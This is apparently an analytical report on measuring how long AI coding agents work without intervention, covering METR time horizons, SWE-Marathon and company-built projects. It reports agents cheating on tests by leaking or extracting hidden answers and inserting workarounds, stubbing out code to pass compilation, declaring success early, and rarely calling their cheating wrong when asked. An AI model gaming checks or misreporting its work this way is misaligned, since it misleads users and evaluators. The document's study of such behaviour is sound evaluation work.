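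Training probably encourages models to take shortcuts. Companies reward models during training when a program confirms that they have reached a goal, and a shortcut that passes the program's check can earn the same reward as doing the task properly.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured cheating by altering benchmark tasks so that no legitimate solution could pass, which meant that any agent that passed had cheated. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. On ordinary tasks, detecting cheating requires reading the records of the runs. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower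 bounds because the model can miss cases.

Reading the record of what an agent did is more reliable than asking the agent. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated, and that when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, Muse Spark 1.3 had 39%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models ranged from 75% to 78%. Two agents with the same pass rate could therefore have done very different amounts of honest work. A CheatBench author told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce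 cheating, so a cheating rate partly depends on what the testers told the agent.

In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's measurements unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

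| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The results are so far apart because the cheating affected some of the few long tasks that a strong model's horizon depends on. With the slope worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would pass 44% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 270-hour horizon would pass 87%. Doubling the number of passes on the longest tasks therefore multiplies the horizon by about 24.

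Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures makes sense for anyone who wants to hand work to an agent, because a faked result is no use to them. But it may understate what the model can do, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. That possibility matters more to someone assessing how dangerous a model could be.

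METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research work, and that it would not make fully automated AI R&D possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it, and some of the evidence came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

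### Attempts, budgets and help

Some published scores are based on several attempts at each task. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to reading companies' launch charts, explains the two usual notations. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. Suppose an agent always passes a third of its tasks, always fails another third, and passes the rest half the time, which is roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours. The agent would succeed in 50% of single runs, but its pass@4 would be about 65% and its pass^4 about 35%.

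The 65% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four attempts worked. In a benchmark, the hidden tests show this, but a customer usually has no such tests. A person then has to compare the results and pick one, so the work is no longer fully unattended.

A tight limit on a run's time or text turns slow successes into failures, so METR checks after each evaluation whether the limits were high enough. With a generous limit, an agent may succeed only by spending more than a programmer would be paid for the same work. A completion rate without a cost per run therefore doesn't show whether the agent is worth using.

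Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as help. Answering the agent's question is help, even if the answer is only "go on", because the agent would otherwise have stopped. Restarting a run from the beginning after a server breaks down, as METR often has to do, is not help, because the agent keeps nothing from the failed attempt. Repairing the server while the agent keeps its progress is a borderline case, because an unattended agent would have had to cope with the fault or fail. Comments from a second model that reviews the work are part of the scaffold, so they don't count as help. Without rules like these, readers can't interpret OpenAI's statement that its agents succeeded at research tasks "on their own".

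The 16% in the invented example comes from counting all ten helped runs as failures. Some of those agents might have recovered without the message, so the true unattended success rate could be higher. The company can find out only by repeating the jobs with nobody allowed to step in.

Finally, the rate depends on which runs are counted. Suppose the company had started 125 runs and dropped 25 because users had stopped them early or nobody could tell whether they had worked. Counting those 25 as failures lowers the 60% to 48% and the 16% to 13%. People tend to stop runs that are going badly, so leaving them out usually inflates the agent's success rate. If the outcomes of the 25 are unclear, the company can publish a range, from 13% if all of them failed to 33% if all of them succeeded without help.

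### Questions to ask about a published rate

- Who or what graded the results, and has anyone compared those grades with the judgment of people who would have to use the code?
- Has anyone checked that the tests accept correct solutions written in a different way?
- Could the model have seen the tasks or their solutions in training?
- Who read the runs for cheating, and did they count cheating runs as failures, count them as successes or drop them?
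- How many attempts did the agent get at each task, and who chose among the results?
- What were the limits on time and text, and what did an average run cost?
- Which human messages and actions did the testers allow, and do runs with help count as completed?
- How many runs did the testers start, and what happened to those missing from the total?

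## Results on test tasks that take people days or weeks

METR's newest measurements, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026, put the time horizon of the best models at about one working week. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that METR's updated suite includes tasks far longer than those in the original set. The one-week figure is second-hand and rounded, and it presumably refers to 50% success, the rate METR usually quotes first.

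| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high because they come from METR's January release, before METR corrected its fitting program. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because its cheating made METR's measurement unusable.

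METR gives only a lower limit for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon because its older suite had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. The suite has more of the shorter tasks needed to estimate the 80% horizon, which Naam gives as 4 hours. The 50% horizon this implies depends on how quickly success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. It is 32 hours with the slope that fits Opus 4.6, but about 12 hours with Ord's constant failure rate, which is less than METR's lower limit.

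A time horizon of one working week for Astra is consistent with the earlier measurements. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, it would reach about 46 hours in September. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours by converting scores on Anthropic's capability index into task lengths. His estimate is only partly independent of METR's because his conversion relies on models that METR has measured. Among those models, about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

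The result also supports a forecast that a METR employee made earlier in the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the employee no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. The main evidence was Opus 4.6's record on 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

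### How fast the horizon doubles

Estimates of the doubling time lead to very different forecasts. METR published three in January, for different groups of models, and Faisal reports a fourth from the November update.

| Models and date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 7 times |
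| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first three rows use the same measurements and differ only in where the trend line starts. Starting it in 2024 instead of 2023 more than doubles the growth predicted over the next year. The November doubling time is longer than the 89-day one, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR lowered its estimates for the strongest models in March and then changed the tasks. In January, enlarging the task suite was enough by itself to shorten one doubling time by about a fifth.

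Faisal's article also gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but Kwa and colleagues found about seven. The trend has therefore sped up more since that chart than Faisal implies.

METR treats the trend as exponential because an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no sign of growth levelling off. But a curve that will level off later looks exponential at first, and METR points out that small differences in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. The good fit so far therefore can't show how long the growth will last.

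### How reliable is the working week?

The figures for how long each task takes a person are a large source of doubt, but METR's analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in those figures, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons themselves changed much more. Including the failed human attempts, which METR discards, raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical by the usual difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as about 17 hours or as long as 92, a range from about two working days to more than two working weeks.

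ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might affect the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data. Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary tester longer than the recorded times, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows.

Timing more people on long tasks would help, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the equivalent tasks would then be 320 hours long, and timing people on them would take 32,000 hours and cost more than ten million dollars. Researchers are therefore likely to keep estimating how long people take on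 the tasks that determine the strongest models' horizons.

### Twenty projects of one to ten weeks

Some researchers have built benchmarks out of whole software projects. The best documented is *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026). Its 20 tasks would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. The median run takes 2,347 steps, compared with 187 on the original SWE-bench.

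Eight of the tasks involve rebuilding, extending or translating existing software. In one, the agent must port Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, from the programming language Go to Rust. In another, it must write a C compiler. In five tasks, the agent must build a working copy of a product, such as the chat service Slack or an Excel-like spreadsheet. Another five are machine learning jobs, including training a small language model to follow instructions better. The last two are optimisation problems.

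Each task comes with a goal, a starting environment and, in most cases, some tests that the agent can run repeatedly. Stricter hidden tests then determine the result. The Kubernetes port has about 3,600 of these hidden tests. For most of the product copies, a second AI agent also operates the finished program's on-screen interface to check whether it works.

Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues checked that a human-written solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work. These checks address several of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but they can't guarantee that the hidden tests accept every valid solution.

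Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task, for 100 runs per combination and 1,300 in all. The combinations included Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and seven models in Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

Cheating was common. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent appeared to start taking a shortcut, for example by probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, it delivered work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. This happened in 26% of runs for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The defences caught all 132 of these cases that the audit identified, so none of them raised a score. An audit can only find cheating that leaves traces, so some of the passes may still be undeserved.

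Epoch AI was more positive in April, when it presented MirrorCode as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. MirrorCode has 24 tasks in which agents rebuild existing programs. Desai and colleagues criticise it for using only one grading method. The two findings are still compatible, because an agent that fails most projects of one to ten weeks may finish some of them.

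### Why a model with a long horizon still fails most projects

A pass rate below 30% is roughly what METR's formula gives for tasks this long, so it is consistent with METR's horizons. This table uses the slope worked out earlier for Opus 4.6, on the assumption that it also applies to Astra.

| 50% time horizon | Chance on a 40-hour task | Chance on a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 31% | 9% |
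| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 50% | 18% |

The comparison is rough. The older suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so applying the formula here is a large extrapolation. METR's page also listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the main models in SWE-Marathon, among those without a measured horizon. Even so, the length of the projects explains most of the apparent conflict. Ord's constant failure rate would give much lower odds. Under it, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 10% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and practically no chance of finishing a 400-hour one.

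The time limits also made the projects harder. Desai and colleagues stopped each run after two to ten hours, depending on the task. To finish a 400-hour project in ten hours, an agent has to work 40 times as fast as the expert, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people. The agents also couldn't plan around the limit because they didn't know it, whereas agents in FrontierSWE, another benchmark of long software work, do. A customer who would otherwise wait ten weeks for a program might let an agent run for three days, and SWE-Marathon doesn't show how often an agent would succeed with that much time.

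The grading is also strict. For product copies with an interface check, the final score is the lower of the automatic test and interface results, so a server that passes every automatic test still fails if its web page is broken. In one optimisation task, a program gets no credit unless it runs in fewer than 1,250 processor cycles. This is a fair way to measure finished work, but a failed run may contain weeks' worth of usable code that the pass rate doesn't count.

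In other respects, these projects are easier for an agent than ordinary work. The goal is written down in full, and many tasks require the agent to copy the behaviour of an existing program. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, partly because most jobs lack such clear criteria. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. In October, its agents completed without help only 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. Naam, who analysed the data, acknowledges that some of the requests may have been ambiguous or impossible.

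SWE-Marathon tested models from early 2026, which are no longer the newest. If the best horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have more than tripled between June and December. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the 30% ceiling as the limit for Astra.

### How long runs fail

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs, covering about half of the tasks, and identify the main cause of each failure. They set aside 79 runs whose cause was unclear and 141 in which the test system crashed before the agent had done anything. If such crashes count as failures in the published pass rates, those rates understate what the agents can do.

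| Main cause of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered code did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Time ran out | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent cheated | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

The categories overlap. A run with any sign of cheating counted as cheating, even if the agent had also stopped early. The runs GPT-5.5 judged included its own. The table is a reasonable guide to the most common problems, but small differences between categories mean little.

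Stopping early was most common with GPT-5.5 in Codex, where it accounted for 15% of failures. In some runs on the benchmark, agents declared the task infeasible and gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did not cheat in any of the failures examined, but 20% of them came mainly from poor checking.

The share of GPT-5.5's failures due to cheating also varied with the scaffold. It was 24% in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2, although the second figure is based on only 42 failures.

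In 524 of the 526 classified failures, the agent had not tested its work well enough to find the fault. Desai and colleagues suggest that better testing could have exposed many of the defects before submission. That is plausible, but the figure explains little, because almost any agent that delivers broken code must have missed something. An agent that finds a fault may also be unable to repair it.

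In the records, agents also lost track of what they had already done. In one run, an agent in the Terminus 2 scaffold made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Runs with long stretches of repetition rarely succeeded. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 41.9% among the runs with the least repetition and 3.2% among those with the most.

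The average SWE-Marathon run processed 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the longest processed 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. The rest were mostly instructions, tool descriptions and tool results that it read repeatedly. A single long run can cost hundreds of dollars.

Terminus 2 summarised the history (compaction) in 71 scored runs, and none of them passed. Of the other scored runs, 8.9% passed, and at that rate about six of the 71 would have passed. The summaries may have left out something important. It may also be that only runs already going badly became long enough to need a summary.

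### Is a long task more than many short ones?

Most of the evidence on long runs has the same ambiguity. An agent might fail a ten-week project because one of its many steps goes wrong, as in Ord's account, or because long projects also require other abilities, such as keeping to a plan or remembering why an earlier decision was made. As agents became more reliable on short tasks, the first problem would shrink, but the second might not.

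A stuck agent repeats itself and uses more text whatever caused it to get stuck, so repetition and failed compaction may not be signs of the second problem. Harder tasks could also produce longer runs, so Desai and colleagues compared runs of the same task. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. With about 260 runs in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The comparison also mixes models and scaffolds, and GPT-5.5 typically used 12 times as many tokens in Codex as in Terminus 2.

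A better test would give an agent each part of a project separately, and then the whole project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has ten parts and the agent succeeds at each part 90% of the time. If the parts are independent and one failure ruins the project, the agent should complete the whole about 35% of the time. A lower rate, such as 15%, would mean that joining the parts is difficult in itself. If the rate were higher, such as 60%, it would mean that the agent can repair its earlier mistakes, which would make long projects easier than their number of steps suggests. SWE-Marathon tested agents only on whole projects, so its pass rates don't show which of these is true.

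## Judging reports of large programs built by agents

Companies usually decide to report on a large program built by agents after they know how it turned out, whereas researchers choose benchmark tasks before they know whether an agent can finish them. Four company reports from 2026 give enough detail to compare. Only one describes a week of work without intervention, and the resulting program did not build when an outsider tried it.

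That program is FastRender, a web browser made by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. In January, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week and written over a million lines. In February, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote about 100,000 lines of a C compiler, which translates programs in the language C into instructions for a processor. The same month, Lopopolo (2026) described in *Harness engineering* an OpenAI product of about a million lines, none written by hand. In July, Sumner (2026) reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust took 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and is owned by Anthropic, so all four authors work for companies that sell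 coding agents.

| | Browser (Cursor) | C compiler (Anthropic) | Internal product (OpenAI) | Bun port (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by people beforehand | Web standards, reference screenshots, detailed instructions | Outline of the design, test suites | A few templates | The Zig program, its test suite, a porting guide |
| Human work during the project | None during the week-long run | New tests and automatic checks | Priorities, prompts, checking of results | Reading output, changing the agents' instructions |
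| Test of success | Compiler messages, screenshots | Test suites, building real programs | Daily use, reviews mostly by agents | Full test suite on six platforms |
| Cost | Unpublished; outside estimate of several million dollars | Just under $20,000 | Unpublished; three to seven engineers for five months | About $165,000 |
| Main failures | JavaScript switched off, versions that did not compile, code that is hard to change | Missing 16-bit code, buggy assembler and linker, slow output | Agents copied bad patterns | 19 known regressions |
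| Outside checks | Attempted builds, a demonstration, a code analysis | An expert's code review | None known | Evidence that Anthropic ships it |

### What people did before and during the work

Cursor's week-long run counts as unattended. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it.

The project as a whole had more human help than the run itself. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several designs that failed. A single agent lost track of its work and declared success far too early, even though Lin kept prompting it to continue. When given vague instructions to implement web standards, agents worked on obscure features, and they neglected speed until people set explicit time limits. Lin's team changed the instructions between runs as such problems appeared. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm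 of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports the chief executive's claim that the browser "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. That claim describes the run but leaves out the failed attempts from which Cursor learned how to set it up.

Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks, but he kept changing the tests. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to stop this. These changes count as interventions, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is justified. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time.

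Sumner supervised more closely. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's changes, and he had those commands banned. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours. If he hadn't intervened, the agents might have continued for days on a program full of stand-ins.

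People directed the OpenAI project throughout. Lopopolo's team decided what to build, described each task in a prompt, and turned users' feedback into criteria for the agents to meet. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Some agent runs lasted more than six hours, often overnight, but the project took between 15 and 35 person-months of engineering. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. The estimate measures how much the agents sped up the work, not how long they can work alone.

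### Keeping many agents on course

Cursor first gave all its agents the same role. They shared one file that listed which agent was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so 20 of them did only as much work as one to three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

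Lin's team then divided the agents into planners and workers. A planner studies the code and breaks the goal into tasks, but writes no code. If part of the goal is still too big, the planner creates a subplanner for it. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code, and returns the result with notes on problems and surprises. The planner uses those notes to set further tasks. In a demonstration for Willison, one machine working on page styling had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress.

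Because of this division, a worker's context window holds only what its task requires, and the planner's isn't filled with details of every edit. Cursor also used a judge, an agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle began with fresh contexts, which helped correct agents that had drifted from the goal. Cursor later removed the judge because agents had become reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. It also removed an agent that combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of them had to wait for it.

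Carlini's 16 agents had no planner, but they used locks. Each agent claimed a task by creating a separate file for it, and if two chose the same task, the version-control system made one pick another. This probably worked better than Cursor's shared file because agents rarely had to wait for each other. They also had hundreds of independent failing tests to choose from, so the work was already divided.

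For Bun, Sumner had one agent write each change, at least two others look for faults in it, and another apply the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, so they could not be persuaded by that reasoning. One reviewer found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

None of the four projects compared its arrangement with a simpler one under equal conditions. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor later compared two agent swarms by having each rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust. With the same model, the old swarm made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, and had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts and scored higher. Cursor had changed several things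 at once, including the version-control system and the way agents recorded design decisions, so the experiment shows that organisation matters but not which change helped most.

### Existing tests and reference programs

Agents can use a good test suite to find their mistakes without a person's help. The suite also divides a project into small jobs, since each agent can take a different failing test. Bun was especially suitable because its tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. They made more than a million individual checks. Agents could also settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the old one.

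The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days. None of the translated code worked yet, and agents spent most of the remaining nine days fixing errors that the compiler and tests had found, starting with about 16,000 compiler errors.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to locate faults in the compiler the agents were building. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If that kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again, which narrowed down the source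 of the fault. Different agents could then fix different bugs.

This method requires a correct compiler, so it couldn't help someone write the first one. People had spent years on GCC, Bun and their tests, and the reported costs exclude that labour. Agents have the same advantage in MirrorCode's tasks, because they rebuild programs that already exist.

OpenAI's product had no earlier version to copy, and people had to keep deciding what counted as correct. They put many of those decisions into written rules and automatic checks. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, describes this kind of setup, called a harness, as a way to make explicit what experienced developers contribute. Lopopolo warns that the agents' ability to build a feature from one prompt depends heavily on this setup, and that readers shouldn't assume it carries over to other projects.

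The agents building the browser had detailed written standards to follow and reference screenshots to compare their pages with. This was enough to keep them working, but a page can look right in a screenshot even when much of the browser is missing.

### What outsiders found

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the programmer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. They also searched the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). A week later, Willison reported that the browser could display pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still writing that part.

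Both reports can be right. Lin's team let agents save code with small errors because requiring every commit to be correct had halted the whole system. At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover six minutes, and the code may have contained some new error at every point in that time. But embedding-shapes was right that Cursor should have identified a version that worked. Lin later acknowledged that such a system needs a regularly repaired copy for release.

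Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in code that scores 4. It sells the tool that produced these scores, but the scores are consistent with Lin's statement that the code was imperfect.

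The firm also estimated that one person would need about 110 years to write the browser. It based this on the amount of code, so padding the program would raise the estimate. Willison (2026) describes a much smaller attempt by embedding-shapes, who guided a single agent for three days and got a basic browser in 20,000 lines. This browser may do less than FastRender, but it shows that the number of lines or agents is a poor measure of the result.

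Some critics were too pessimistic. In a forum discussion of the experiment, polyglotfacto concluded that unsupervised AI cannot write a browser engine, but one disappointing browser doesn't establish that, particularly when Cursor was still changing its instructions and its system.

The compiler did better under inspection. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini himself describes its limits. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, but on x86, the kind in most PCs, it needs GCC for an early part of the startup code, because the agents' version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with its optimisations off.

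Bun passed its whole test suite before Sumner merged the new code, and he checked that no tests were being skipped. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check. Zig always ran that line, but Rust removed the check from release builds, so the list was no longer updated in those builds. Sumner reports that his team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

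Sumner also reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public. This supports the claim that people use the port every day, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

### One success is not a success rate

Each of these projects shows that a result is possible with a particular model, scaffold, budget, set of tests and group of people, but not how often another team would succeed. Even if a team announces its project in advance and succeeds on its only attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%.

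Most teams don't announce their attempts in advance. Suppose 50 teams each try a project that agents have a 10% chance of finishing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If only successful teams publish, readers will almost certainly see a success, just as they would if agents had a 90% chance of finishing. Readers can't estimate the success rate from published successes, however many there are, unless they also know how many attempts failed.

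devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that on 9 May, when the port passed 99.8% of the tests, Sumner wrote that there was a "very high chance" the code would be thrown away. If it had been, he might never have published a detailed account of the costs and mistakes. Cursor's January post also mentioned several other experiments that were still running, and readers could not tell how they would end.

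Carlini's account is more useful in this respect because he had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This comparison is better evidence of progress than the final compiler alone, though some of the improvement may have come from Carlini's tests and scaffold.

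Cursor's SQLite experiment comes closer to a fair test. The agents received the 835-page manual, but no source code, tests, copy of the program or internet access. Cursor graded the results with a hidden suite of millions of database queries. After four hours, the new swarm's runs scored between 73% and 85%, and every configuration of models eventually reached 100%, at costs from $1,339 to $20,057. Several successes on one task make luck a less likely explanation. But SQLite's source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, and a high success rate on one well-documented program is weak evidence of how agents would do on others. To estimate the success rate for large projects in general, a company would have to choose many projects in advance, run each one several times, and publish every result.

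## How often agents finish real work without intervention

AI companies also record the ordinary jobs their employees give to coding agents, including those that fail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used such records to publish success rates by task length, and Anthropic has published rates by difficulty. These rates don't share the showcase projects' bias towards successes, but they have other weaknesses: employees choose which jobs to delegate, and at OpenAI and Anthropic an AI model judges the results.

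### OpenAI's success rates

For its September post, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its research staff's coding sessions from January to July. This classifier estimated how long each task would take a person, sorted the tasks by that estimate, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. The research staff include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks go well beyond scientific work.

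OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, so the success rate over all tasks could be higher or lower. It also left out any point on its chart that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which removed the noisiest rates, probably including some for very long tasks.

The September success rates include tasks that succeeded with a person's help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention.

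OpenAI's November update, *The jagged frontier*, gives the more useful number, the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention at all.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Readers therefore can't combine the September and November figures into one trend. But the March and October figures both use the new method, so the change doesn't explain the rise between them.

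The other 54% of the shorter tasks include some that an agent finished with help from a researcher, even if that help was a single message. If more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, agents completed over 70% of all tasks of that length, with or without help. This estimate is rough because it combines two methods and two periods.

### Which tasks agents finish

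The rates also differ greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI's figures by category cover 1 August to 18 October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the rate for launching training runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

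| Kind of work | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Some of these categories are broader than others and may overlap. Still, agents did best at reading and reporting, and worst at building or starting something that then has to work.

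Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the average depends on the mix of tasks people assign. Suppose researchers gave agents only two types of task, monitoring and writing inference code. If monitoring rose from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the average success rate would rise from about 39% to 66% even if the agents had not improved.

OpenAI warns that a change of this kind may explain part of the rise since March. Its September post partly supports this. All categories of agent work had grown since January, but OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring, the two categories with the highest success rates, as notable increases. Researchers may also have learned which requests agents handle well. Either change would mean that the doubling from 23% to 46% overstates how much the agents improved.

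Other changes could have the opposite effect. OpenAI also reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work, which may be harder than older tasks of the same length. The time bands adjust for the length of a task but not for how vague the request is.

### Anthropic's records

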